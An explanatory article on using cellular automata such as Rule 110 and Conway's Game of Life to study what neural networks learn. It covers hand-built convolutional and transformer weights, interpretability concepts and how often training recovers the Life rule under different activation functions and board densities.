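# Cellular automata as test cases for what neural networks learn

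## Cellular automata and why a known rule is useful

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states. At every step, all the cells update at once according to the same local rule. "Local" means that a cell's next state depends only on the current states of its neighbourhood, a small set of cells around it that normally includes the cell itself. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann developed the idea in the 1940s, John Conway's Game of Life made it popular in the 1970s, and Stephen Wolfram began a systematic study of the simplest one-dimensional cases in the 1980s.

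Since the early 1990s, researchers have also used cellular automata to study neural networks. They pick a rule, generate grids with it, and train a network to predict each grid from the one before. They can then compare the network's predictions with the rule. This isn't possible in most uses of machine learning, because the rule that generated the data is unknown.

If a cellular automaton has few states and a small neighbourhood, a rule table can define its rule in full by listing every neighbourhood pattern and the next state it produces. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting grid gives a sequence of grids called a rollout. In most computer experiments the grid wraps around, with the right edge joined to the left and the top to the bottom, so every cell has a full set of neighbours.

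### Two rules worked by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells with two states, 0 and 1, in which the neighbourhood of a cell is the cell and its immediate neighbours on the left and right. Three two-state cells can form 2^3 = 8 patterns, so the rule table has eight lines. Each line can hold a 0 or a 1, which makes 2^8 = 256 elementary rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing the eight outputs in a fixed order, from pattern 111 down to pattern 000, and reading the result as a binary number. Rule 110 has the outputs 01101110, which is 110 in binary:

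| Pattern (left, centre, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A ring of eight cells starts in the states 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The first cell is 0, its left neighbour is the last cell, which is also 0, and its right neighbour is 1. This gives the pattern 001, so the first cell becomes 1. The next four cells have the patterns 011, 110, 101 and 010, and all become 1. The sixth has the pattern 100 and becomes 0, and the last two both have 000 and stay 0. Every lookup uses the old row, even after some new states have been computed. The new row is 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0.

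That step used seven of the table's eight lines. The pattern 111 did not occur, so an observer who saw only that step could not tell Rule 110 from Rule 238, whose table differs only in that 111 produces a 1. In the next step, the three cells inside the run of 1s have the pattern 111 and turn to 0, which rules out Rule 238. The row becomes 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1. A sample of a rule's behaviour can therefore leave part of the rule undetermined, even when the table has only eight lines.

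The Game of Life is played on a two-dimensional grid whose cells are either dead or alive. Each cell's neighbourhood is the 3 by 3 block centred on it. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, state the rule in terms of N, the number of live cells among the other eight cells in the block. A cell is alive at the next step if N = 3, or if N = 2 and the cell is alive now. Otherwise, it is dead.

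If a dead cell has live neighbours at its upper left, right and lower right, then N = 3 and the cell is born. A live cell in the same surroundings would survive. Without the lower-right neighbour, N would be 2, and a live cell would survive while a dead one would stay dead. This is the only count at which the cell's own state affects the result. With four live neighbours, the cell is dead at the next step either way.

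Nine two-state cells can form 2^9 = 512 patterns, so a complete table for a 3 by 3 neighbourhood has 512 lines, and there are 2^512 such tables, or about 10^154. In general, V states and a neighbourhood of k cells give V^k patterns and V^(V^k) deterministic rules (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Spatial Induction Heads*). Life belongs to a much smaller family, in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of live neighbours. These form 2 × 9 = 18 combinations, so the family has 2^18 = 262,144 rules. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) uses this family for its experiments. A computer can check all 512 lines of a table in a moment, but no network could be trained on more than a tiny fraction of the 2^512 rules.

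### Networks, training and interpretability

A neural network is a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and typically passes the sums through a fixed curve or threshold, called an activation function. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, does not include the cellular automaton's rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns.

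A convolutional network applies a small filter, often 3 by 3 cells, with the same weights at every position on the grid, much as a cellular automaton applies the same local rule to every cell. In the networks that Ahmed and Davis train on Life, one layer of 3 by 3 filters collects information about each cell's neighbourhood, and later layers, which work on one cell position at a time, turn that information into the cell's next state.

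A transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, works on a sequence of symbols called tokens. Its attention layers let each position collect information from other positions, in amounts that depend on the tokens and their positions. To feed a grid to a transformer, the experimenter has to flatten it row by row, which separates cells that were vertical neighbours. Each of Guo and Liu's 8 by 8 grids becomes 64 tokens, and the neighbourhood that decides a cell's next state becomes three runs of three tokens roughly 64 places back. At the edges of the grid, even those runs are split. A convolutional network has neighbourhoods built in, but a transformer usually has to learn which tokens are neighbours before it can learn anything about the rule.

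Interpretability is the effort to understand what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural work, which compares only inputs and outputs, from mechanistic work, which examines the weights and internal activity. One common tool is the probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the number of live neighbours, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change or remove some of the internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

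### What the experimenter gains

Training data is easy to generate. Ahmed and Davis generate new random 32 by 32 grids throughout training, and since there are 2^1024 such grids, the same one will practically never appear twice. They count updates to the weights instead of passes through the data because there is no fixed dataset. A network trained this way cannot succeed by memorising whole grids. It could perhaps memorise the 512 lines of the rule's table, but that would amount to learning the rule.

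If a network's prediction for a cell depends only on that cell's neighbourhood, it can be tested exhaustively, with 8 checks for an elementary rule and 512 for Life. Such a network, if it passes, will get rollouts of any length right. Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor substitute for these checks. Only 140 of the 512 patterns in Life lead to a live cell, so a network that always predicted "dead" would be right on 73% of them. Small errors also accumulate over a rollout. In Guo and Liu's main test a rollout contains 512 predicted cells, and at 99.9% accuracy per cell, independent errors would put at least one mistake in about two rollouts in five.

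A transformer can use the whole grid to predict one cell, and a deep convolutional network often can too. The prediction might therefore change with the state of a cell on the far side of the grid. In that case, testing the 512 possible patterns of a 3 by 3 neighborhood no longer covers every case, and an 8 by 8 grid has 2^64 possible states, too many to test.

The experimenter can also choose how complicated the rule is. *CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025) is a benchmark of puzzles in which a model has to work out an unfamiliar one-dimensional rule from five examples. Lžičař varied the number of states from two to six and the neighbourhood from three cells to seven. He also controlled Langton's lambda, the share of lines in the rule table that output anything other than a designated resting state. For Rule 110, with 0 as the resting state, lambda is 5/8. Because the rules are exact, he could calculate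 what share of the patterns in each puzzle's question had already appeared in its examples, a figure with no equivalent in benchmarks made of ordinary text. He kept that share at half or more.

A rule that is simple to state can still be hard for a neural network to learn. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when its left and right neighbours differ, and under Rule 150, it becomes 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports that models trained on Rule 150 fitted small training sets but rarely generalised beyond them, and as the sets grew, the models eventually failed to fit even the training data within the time allowed. Models trained on Rule 90 generalised over a wider range of dataset sizes. How hard a rule is for a given network to learn therefore has to be tested by experiment, because measures of complexity describe only the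 rule itself.

The last advantage is that the experimenter already knows the rule. Guo and Liu observe that models often predict well without having recovered the process behind their data, and that such failures are hard to analyse when the process is unknown. With a cellular automaton, the experimenter can trace a mistake to a particular line of the rule table.

### The first experiments

Wulff and Hertz started this line of work in *Learning Cellular Automaton Dynamics with Neural Networks* (1992). They asked whether a network could find a rule from a recorded history, the reverse of the usual problem of finding what behaviour follows from a rule. In *Learning Graph Cellular Automata* (2021), Grattarola, Livi and Alippi call this work seminal and present it as the forerunner of later research on convolutional networks and on neural cellular automata, whose rules are themselves trained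 networks.

The networks were very small by present standards. Each cell had one unit and no hidden layers. The unit received the states in the cell's neighbourhood and products of those states. Wulff and Hertz trained the networks on Life and on nine elementary rules that produce chaotic patterns. For the elementary rules, they used rings of 60 cells and histories of 1,000 steps. They then tested for three degrees of success, from weakest to strongest: continuing the one history the network had trained on, reproducing the automaton's long-run behaviour from other starting rows, and learning the rule. To test whether a network had learned the rule, they checked every neighbourhood pattern at every cell.

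When all the cells shared one set of weights, as in a convolutional network, the networks reproduced the long-run behaviour of all nine chaotic rules after no more than ten steps of history, but they learned the complete rule in only four cases. The likely reason is the same as in the hand-worked example. Wulff and Hertz began recording 100 steps after a random start, once the automaton had settled down, and by then some patterns may never occur again. A network can therefore predict everything the automaton goes on to do and still have the wrong rule table. Surprisingly, the networks learned Life's full rule more easily, from almost any stretch of its long transient history. Without shared weights, no network learned any rule in full, and the network trained on Life could not even continue its own training history.

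### What the rule does and does not fix

Nobody can write down a table of this kind for language. Researchers know that a language model is trained mainly to predict the next token of a text, but they do not know the function that would do this well. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note how difficult it is to write a symbolic algorithm for next-token prediction from end to end. Researchers therefore have to discover departures from the expected behaviour one at a time. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe one in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Counting has a definite answer to compare the model's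 output with, but most of what a language model does has no such answer.

Even for a cellular automaton, "knowing the right answer" can mean several things. Ku and colleagues borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and their physical realisation. For a network trained on a cellular automaton, these correspond to the input-output function, the intermediate quantities the network computes, and the mechanism in the weights that computes them. The rule that generated the data determines only the input-output function.

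The rule of Life can be applied by several different procedures. One is to count the live cells among the eight neighbours and then check the centre cell, as in the statement by Ahmed and Davis. Another is to count the live cells among all nine. The centre cell is then alive at the next step if the total is 3, or if the total is 4 and the centre is alive now. The two procedures agree on all 512 patterns of the nine-cell block, but only the first computes the number of live neighbours. A third procedure compares the block with each of the 140 patterns that lead to a live cell, without counting. Because all three give the same outputs, testing a network on every pattern cannot show which one it uses. If a researcher probes for the neighbour count and fails to find it, that does not show that the network has made an error.

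Tasks other than Life also allow this freedom. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting. They then built transformers that carry out each one.

The weights are even less constrained. Wulff and Hertz noted that a whole region of weight settings produces the same rule table. Even a single network with fixed weights can be described in many incompatible ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) split a mechanistic explanation into what algorithm a network carries out and where in the network it does so. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, which is the function Rule 90 applies to a cell's left and right neighbours. They found 85 sub-networks that compute the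 function perfectly on their own, and on average more than 500 consistent ways to read each one as a set of logic gates.

A researcher who wants to know a network's mechanism in advance, as well as its function, has to build that mechanism into the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes compiling a known program into a network's weights or forcing a network to follow a chosen algorithm during training. Training on grids from a known rule does not by itself guarantee that the network will use a particular mechanism.

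## How network weights can carry out a rule

For every rule table, there are weights that make a neural network follow the rule exactly, and they can be found without training. A person can work out the weights for Life with pencil and paper, and the resulting network is small enough to check by hand.

### Life as two thresholds

A network computes weighted sums, so it helps to restate Life in terms of sums. As before, N is the number of live cells among a cell's eight neighbours. Let T be the number of live cells in the whole 3 by 3 neighbourhood, including the cell itself. A cell is alive at the next step if T is at least 3 and N is at most 3, and dead otherwise.

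This gives the same results as the usual rule. If N is 3, T is 3 or 4, so both conditions hold. If N is 2, T reaches 3 only if the cell is already alive, so live cells survive and dead cells stay dead. If N is 0 or 1, T is below 3, and if N is 4 or more, the second condition fails. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, build their networks on this version of the rule. *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, an online notebook from 2020, includes a check showing that the two versions agree on all 512 patterns.

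A network needs two thresholds because a cell ends up dead if it has too few live neighbours or too many. Many convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with 0. If a ReLU unit gives all eight neighbours the same weight, its output can only rise or only fall as the number of live neighbours grows. The network has to combine two such units to respond to the middle of the range.

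### A Life network with 25 parameters

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give a complete set of weights for Life. Their network has three convolutional layers, the first of which has two 3 by 3 filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the nine cells and adds a constant, called a bias.

One filter measures crowding, with a weight of 1 for each neighbour, a weight of 1/10 for the centre cell, and a bias of −3. Its output is A = ReLU(N + C/10 − 3), where N is the number of live neighbours and C is the centre cell's state, 0 or 1. The other filter measures the total number of live cells, T = N + C, with nine weights of 1 and a bias of −2. Its output is B = ReLU(T − 2), which is above 0 whenever T is at least 3.

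The middle layer has a single 1 by 1 filter, which takes A and B for one cell and computes ReLU(B − 10A). B is the signal for a live cell, and A cancels it when there are too many neighbours:

| Centre cell | N | A (crowding) | B (total) | B − 10A | After ReLU | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
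| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | −8 | 0 | Dead |
| Alive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| Alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| Alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | 0 | Dead |

With no live neighbours, A and B are both 0. Each live neighbour beyond the fourth adds 1 to both A and B, which lowers B − 10A by 9, so the result stays at 0. That covers all 512 patterns, because the filters give every neighbour the same weight.

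Without the 1/10, A would be 0 for a live cell with three live neighbours, and the middle layer would output 2 instead of 1. This wouldn't matter for a single step, but if the output went into a second copy of the network, the copy would count that cell twice.

The last layer multiplies the result by 40, subtracts 20, and applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A 0 becomes about 0.000000002, and a 1 falls short of 1 by the same amount. The earlier layers have already applied the rule, and Springer and Kenyon include this last one for convenience in training.

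Each 3 by 3 filter has nine weights and a bias, so the two filters have 20 parameters. The middle layer adds two weights and a bias, which is 0 here, and the output layer adds one weight and one bias, for a total of 25. To predict Life n steps ahead, Springer and Kenyon stack n copies of the first two layers and keep one output layer at the end. Each copy has 23 parameters, so the network has 23n + 2 parameters in 2n + 1 layers. For five steps, the network has 117 parameters in 11 layers, even though a cell's state after five steps can depend on a square of 121 cells, which has 2^121 possible patterns.

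### Networks for any rule table

This network can be so small because Life depends only on N and C. Most of the 2^512 tables for a 3 by 3 neighbourhood have no such regularity. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) describes two general constructions that don't need this regularity. In both, as in the Life network, a single layer of 3 by 3 filters takes the neighbourhood as input.

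The shallow construction stores the rule table as a set of filters, one for each pattern. Each filter has a weight of 1 wherever its pattern has a live cell, a large negative weight wherever it has a dead cell, and a bias of 1 minus the number of live cells. For the pattern 101 in an elementary rule, the weights could be 1, −10 and 1, with a bias of −1. On 101 itself, the filter gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either outer cell is dead, the sum is 0 or less, and if the centre cell is alive, the sum is at most −9. The ReLU changes negative sums to 0, so the filter outputs 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other pattern.

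At most one template can match, so the next layer only has to add up the outputs. A table with 512 lines needs at most 512 templates. Patterns that lead to a dead cell don't need one, because a sum of 0 already stands for a dead cell. Rule 110 therefore needs five templates, and Life needs 140. At ten parameters each, the Life templates use 1,400 parameters, compared with 20 in the first layer of Springer and Kenyon's network. If cells have more than two states, Gilpin first adds two layers that turn each state into a set of on-off signals, but the number of patterns grows quickly, reaching 19,683 for a 3 by 3 neighbourhood with three states.

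The deep construction searches the rule table in stages. It first splits the nine cells into a group of five and a group of four. The five cells can form 32 patterns and the four can form 16, so 48 filters provide one for each partial pattern. For any neighbourhood, exactly two filters turn on, one from each group, and together they identify which of the 512 patterns is present. Later layers merge patterns that have the same output, reducing 512 distinct codes to 256, then 128, and so on, until one code remains for "alive" and one for "dead". This takes eight merging layers if half of the table's outputs are 1.

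Gilpin illustrates a merge with a smaller code, in which two out of five units are on. A filter with the weights −1, −2, −1, 0 and −2 and a bias of 2 outputs 1 for the codes 10010 and 00110, and 0 for the other eight. These two codes are easy to merge because the fourth unit is on in both. Codes that share no such unit are harder to merge. Gilpin writes out the weights for the templates, but not for a whole search network.

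The search can also use fewer than eight layers, since a filter can merge more than two codes at once. After the 48 partial templates, a single further layer with 32 filters would be enough for any table. Each filter would correspond to one five-cell pattern and turn on when that pattern occurs with any four-cell pattern that completes it to a live outcome. Adding up the 32 outputs would give the next state.

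For Life, Gilpin builds a third network that uses the rule's structure. One of its 3 by 3 filters copies the centre cell, and four count the live neighbours with biases of −1, −2, −3 and −4. The next layer has two units. One outputs 1 when the cell has exactly three live neighbours, and the other outputs 1 when the cell is alive and has exactly two. A final layer adds these outputs. This network implements the usual statement of the rule, whereas Springer and Kenyon's network follows the version with two thresholds.

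| Construction | 3 by 3 filters | Layers after them | Rules it can carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin, templates | Up to 512 (140 for Life) | 1 | Any two-state rule |
| Gilpin, search | 48 | Up to 8 in the halving scheme | Any two-state rule |
| Gilpin, Life network | 5 | 2 | Life, and similar counting rules with other settings |
| Springer and Kenyon | 2 | 2 | Life |

The general constructions need wider or deeper networks because of their generality. Gilpin suggests that templates are efficient for many automata, because computers can apply many filters with little computation, but that a layered search may be better for automata with many states or large neighbourhoods.

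*Cellular automata, many-valued logic, and deep neural networks* (2024) shows that many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true, can describe automata with any number of states, and that deep ReLU networks naturally express statements in this logic. For example, a basic operation in this logic adds two truth values, x and y, and caps the result at 1, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

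### How one transformer block can do it

A transformer has no filters, so it has to collect the neighbours' states through attention. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) proves that a single transformer block, an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network, can carry out any of the 256 elementary rules. In Gray's construction, attention collects the neighbours' states and the feedforward network applies the rule table at each position separately.

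An attention layer has several heads, each of which collects information separately. Gray uses one head for the left neighbour and one for the right. He spaces the cells of the ring evenly around a circle, and each cell's token carries the coordinates of its point. At cell i, the left head scores every cell by the cosine of the angle between that cell and cell i − 1, so cell i − 1 gets the highest score. The head then converts the scores into attention weights that add to 1. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number brings the weight on the left neighbour as close to 1 as required.

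The left head returns a weighted average of the cells' states, with 0 coded as −1 and 1 coded as +1. If more than half of the weight is on the left neighbour, the average has that neighbour's sign, whatever the other cells contain. The right head works the same way. The centre cell doesn't need a head, because a transformer adds the output of attention to each token's existing vector, which already includes that cell's state.

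The feedforward network therefore receives three numbers, L, C and R, whose signs give the states of the left, centre and right cells. It has eight ReLU units, one for each line of the rule table. Suppose for simplicity that the numbers are exactly −1 or +1. The unit for the pattern 101 can then compute ReLU(L − C + R − 2). For 101, this is 3 − 2 = 1. Every other pattern differs in at least one sign, so L − C + R is at most 1 and the unit outputs 0. With the other units built the same way, exactly one unit is on for any pattern. The block adds that unit's output if the table gives 1 for the pattern and subtracts it if the table gives 0, and the sign of the result is the cell's next state. Switching from Rule 110 to Rule 90 would change only which outputs are added and which are subtracted, and the attention weights could stay the same.

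In a real transformer, L, C and R are never exactly −1 or +1, because some attention always goes to other cells and normalisation steps inside the block rescale the numbers. Gray arranges the token's entries in pairs with opposite signs so that normalisation cannot flip a sign. He shows that a suitable threshold exists as long as the largest of the numbers is less than twice the size of the smallest. Sharp enough attention guarantees this.

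The construction needs 12 numbers per token, two heads and eight units. The eight units are in effect Gilpin's templates for a three-cell neighbourhood. For Rule 150, four units are enough, since only four patterns lead to a 1 and the absence of any signal can stand for 0. Gilpin makes the same saving by leaving out templates. Gray also stacks blocks to carry out several steps, one per block. Each block then has six more units, which clear the old states before the next step. This version gives each token 2W + 6 numbers on a ring of W cells, or 208 for the 101-cell rings in his experiments.

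Kazemian and colleagues prove that one shared head can fetch all the neighbours' states, in place of separate heads, if a feedforward network then determines which state came from which cell. They use both methods in a two-layer circuit for rules the transformer has not seen before. Life would not need the states to be separated, because all its rule needs from the neighbours is how many are alive. A head that divided its attention equally among the eight neighbours would return the average of their states, which gives that number.

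### Many networks for one rule

Even very small convolutional networks can implement Life in several quite different ways. Bibin and Dereventsov drop the output layer, which leaves 23 parameters, and replace the first ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Their two filters compute tanh(N + 0.6C − 2.4) and tanh(N + 0.4C − 3.6). The next layer subtracts the second value from the first, doubles the result, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. Both curves are close to −1 when N is small and close to 1 when N is large, so their difference is close to 0. In between, the first curve has risen and the second has not, so the difference is larger.

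This network's outputs are only approximately right. A live cell with two or three live neighbours gets 1.06 and a dead cell with three gets 1.15, instead of 1. A dead cell with two or four gets 0.08 instead of 0, and all other cells get 0. Rounding gives the correct state for every pattern, so accuracy is 100%, but the training error never reaches zero.

A smaller network is possible with less common parts. Springer and Kenyon credit a reviewer with a design that has just one 3 by 3 filter, which counts a cell's live neighbours. An activation function turns the count into 0 if it is two, 1 if it is three, and −1 otherwise. The network adds this value to the cell's current state and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The output therefore matches the current state if the cell has two live neighbours, is 1 if it has three, and is 0 for any other number. Springer and Kenyon's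 own network is thus minimal only among ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU activations.

Squaring would also make a single filter sufficient. (N + C/2 − 3)² is at most 1/4 for every cell that will be alive and at least 1 for every cell that will be dead, so one cut-off separates them. Ahmed and Davis included squaring among the ten activation functions they tried, but their networks kept both filters. The minimum size of a network for Life depends heavily on which activation functions the designer allows.

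Networks of the same design can also implement the same rule in different ways. *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* describes two networks, one with weights set by hand and one trained, each with 23 parameters and sigmoid activations. In the handmade network, one unit responds when N is at most 3, the other responds when T is at least 3, and the cell is alive only if both respond. The trained network uses the same thresholds to detect when a cell should be dead. One of its units responds when N is at least 4, the other responds when T is at most 2, and either one is enough to make the cell dead.

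A network can also carry out a rule without weighted sums. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a network of logic gates in which training selects each gate's operation. The trained network follows the rules of Life perfectly. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 were active, not counting those that only pass an input along.

The exact numbers within each of these designs can also vary. In Springer and Kenyon's network, multiplying the crowding filter's weights and bias by 5 and changing the −10 in the next layer to −2 leaves every output the same. If only the −10 is changed, it can be anything from about −2.3 to just above −15, and the output layer will still put every cell on the correct side of one half for a single step.

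The designs also differ in what a probe could find in the first layer. In Springer and Kenyon's network, A and B are both 0 for a dead cell with zero, one or two live neighbours, so no probe of that layer could tell these counts apart. The first layer of Gilpin's Life network does separate two live neighbours from one.

Representing a rule is easier than learning it. Gray presents his theorem as a result about what a transformer block can compute, and does not claim that gradient descent will find those weights. Ahmed and Davis likewise attribute the difficulty of Life to learning rather than capacity. When Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of the 25-parameter design from random starting weights, only three learned the rule.

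## How often training finds the Game of Life rule

The claim that Life is hard for neural networks to learn comes from those three successes in 64 attempts, a rate of 4.7%. Springer and Kenyon gave each network random boards as input and the same boards n steps later as the target. For every combination of network width and number of steps, they trained 64 networks on one million boards. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and treated cells beyond the edge of the board as dead. They trained the networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and set the learning rate, which controls the overall step size, to 0.001.

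Springer and Kenyon counted a network as successful only if its predictions were perfect. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes a much larger network, a 12-layer transformer called LifeGPT, that predicted 109 of 110 unseen boards without a mistake. LifeGPT would fail by their standard. The standard is strict, but it suits a known rule, because a network that gets even one line of the rule table wrong has learned a different automaton.

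### Wider networks and more steps

Springer and Kenyon measured width by overcompleteness, which is the number of filters in a network divided by the number in the minimal network of the same design. None of the minimal networks learned two or more steps. For more than half of the networks to succeed, they needed three times the minimal number of filters for one step, four times for two steps, and more than 24 times for three or more steps.

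The number of parameters grew faster than these multiples, because each filter takes input from all the filters in the layer before it. The minimal one-step network has 25 parameters, and one with three times the filters has 85. (Ahmed and Davis report 69, but the layer sizes they list add up to 85.) For three steps, the minimal network has 71 parameters, and one with 24 times the filters has about 25,000.

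Networks trained to predict four steps did better than networks trained to predict three, which doesn't fit the pattern. A four-step network has two more layers than a three-step one, and the extra weights may have helped. In this design the number of layers always rises with the number of steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra layers from the effect of a harder task.

Both Gilpin's study and Springer and Kenyon's found that networks with plenty of spare capacity can learn rules like Life's. Gilpin trained wide networks with 12 layers, one that collects each cell's neighbourhood and 11 that process it, and they converged on every rule he tried. Springer and Kenyon's wider networks also usually learned one or two steps of Life. The dispute is about small networks, for which Springer and Kenyon's main figure is imprecise. Three of their 64 runs succeeded, so the true success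 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

### The density of the training boards

Springer and Kenyon also varied the density of the training boards, the share of cells that start alive. The minimal one-step network did best at a density of 0.35, where 14% of runs succeeded. They proposed that the best density is about 0.38, because this leaves the most cells alive after one step.

The rule makes it possible to check that number. Suppose each cell is alive with probability d, independently of the others. A cell will be alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, which has probability 56d³(1−d)⁵, or if it is alive and has exactly two, which has probability 28d³(1−d)⁶. On a board that wraps around, the sum is highest at d = 0.364, where 37% of cells are alive after the step. If the cells beyond the edge are dead instead, cells along the border have fewer neighbours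 that can be alive, so the density that leaves the most cells alive is a little higher. For a 32 by 32 board it is 0.38, which agrees with Springer and Kenyon's figure.

Training may work better at a density near 0.375 because the targets contain more live cells, or because the inputs contain more borderline cases. At 0.375, the average cell has exactly three live neighbours, so many cells are close to the two thresholds that the network has to learn. At 0.5, the average is four. Both explanations favour nearly the same density, so the improvement doesn't show which is right. The improvement itself is also uncertain. If the 14% comes from 64 runs, it represents nine successes, and a difference between nine and three could be due to chance.

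Ahmed and Davis tried to repeat the density result in 2026, with 16 runs at each density. Their ReLU networks with twice the minimal number of filters did best at densities of 0.40 and 0.60, with five successes at each. They concluded that ReLU networks succeed too rarely for so few runs to confirm or refute the proposed optimum.

Density mattered much less with other activation functions. With a trainable polynomial activation, minimal networks succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities, and in 12 of 16 at 0.90. Every kind of network failed at 0.95. At that density, only about one cell in 65,000 is alive after a step, so most batches of eight boards had no live cells in their targets, and a network can do almost perfectly by predicting "dead" for every cell.

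### Minimal networks that usually succeed

Bibin and Dereventsov trained only minimal networks. They compared ReLU with tanh as the first activation function, tried ten optimizers, and trained 100 networks for each combination. Every iteration used a new random 64 by 64 board with a density of 0.38. A run succeeded if the network then predicted every cell correctly on 100 random boards of 100 by 100 cells, a million cells in total. If the test boards had the same density, the rarest pattern, nine live cells, should have appeared about 165 times, so the test covers practically the whole rule table for one step.

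With Adam, 24% of the ReLU networks and 89% of the tanh networks learned the one-step rule. The high success rate of the minimal tanh networks strongly suggests that a network doesn't need a great deal of spare capacity to learn Life.

These rates are somewhat inflated. For each combination, Bibin and Dereventsov tried seven learning rates, with 100 runs each, and kept the best, using the same datasets as in the final evaluation. If all seven learning rates were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate a rate near 24% by about six percentage points on average. That is too little to explain the gap between 24% and Springer and Kenyon's 4.7%. The learning rate doesn't explain it either, since the best one for Adam with ReLU was 0.001, the same as Springer and Kenyon's. But Bibin and Dereventsov had dropped the sigmoid output layer and chosen the density that Springer and Kenyon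 recommended, and either change may have helped.

Ahmed and Davis looked more closely at the activation function. Their starting point was that ReLU is a poor match for Life, because the output of a single unit can't rise and then fall as live neighbours are added. They trained minimal one-step networks with ten different activation functions, using Adam at 0.001 throughout:

| Activation function | Shape | Successful runs |
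|---|---|---|
| Trainable polynomial | A quadratic curve with adjustable coefficients | 128 of 128 |
| Parametric ReLU (PReLU) | A ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs | 124 of 128 |
| Square | x² | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU | A smooth ReLU that dips slightly below zero | 15 of 16 |
| Root square | The input without its sign | 8 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU | A ReLU with a small fixed slope for negative inputs | 4 of 16 |
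| CELU | A ReLU that curves towards a fixed negative value | 1 of 16 |
| Sigmoid | An S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | 0 of 16 |
| Tanh | An S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 | 0 of 16 |
| ReLU | Negative inputs become 0 | 0 of 16 |

The polynomial network is based on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which training adjusts the activation functions instead of the weights between units. It has 34 trainable parameters, nine more than the minimal ReLU network. The extra parameters don't fully explain its success, since squaring adds none and still succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Ahmed and Davis also froze the five parameters after the 3 by 3 filters, leaving 29 to train, and the polynomial network again succeeded in all 128 runs. When they froze the polynomial's coefficients instead, its success rate fell to 78%. The smallest earlier network they cite with a perfect record is a 140-parameter one from 2025 by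 Ferenc and colleagues, which learned Life in all 10 runs.

A match between the shape of the function and the shape of the rule explains part of the table. Square, SiLU and root square, three of the fixed functions that can fall as well as rise, beat all the fixed functions that can only rise. But a network can do fairly well with a function that only rises. When Ahmed and Davis froze the PReLU's slope at 0.25, which prevents it from falling, 59% of 128 runs still succeeded.

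Flat stretches in the activation function may also be part of the explanation. Where the function is flat, small changes to the weights before it don't change the output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent can't improve them. A minimal network is especially vulnerable to this because everything it computes about a cell passes through the one filter in its middle layer. If that filter's ReLU outputs 0 for every cell, the layers before it stop learning. This would explain why a slope of 0.25 for negative inputs helps so much, but not why root square, which has no flat stretch, succeeded only half the time.

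With tanh, 89 of Bibin and Dereventsov's 100 runs succeeded, but none of Ahmed and Davis's 16 did. The most obvious possible cause is the learning rate. Bibin and Dereventsov's search chose 0.03 for Adam with tanh, 30 times the rate that Ahmed and Davis used for all ten functions. The networks also differed, because Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only in the first layer and kept a ReLU in the second. Without runs that change only one of these, we can't tell which mattered more. The table therefore ranks activation functions under one training setup, and tanh might place much higher in another.

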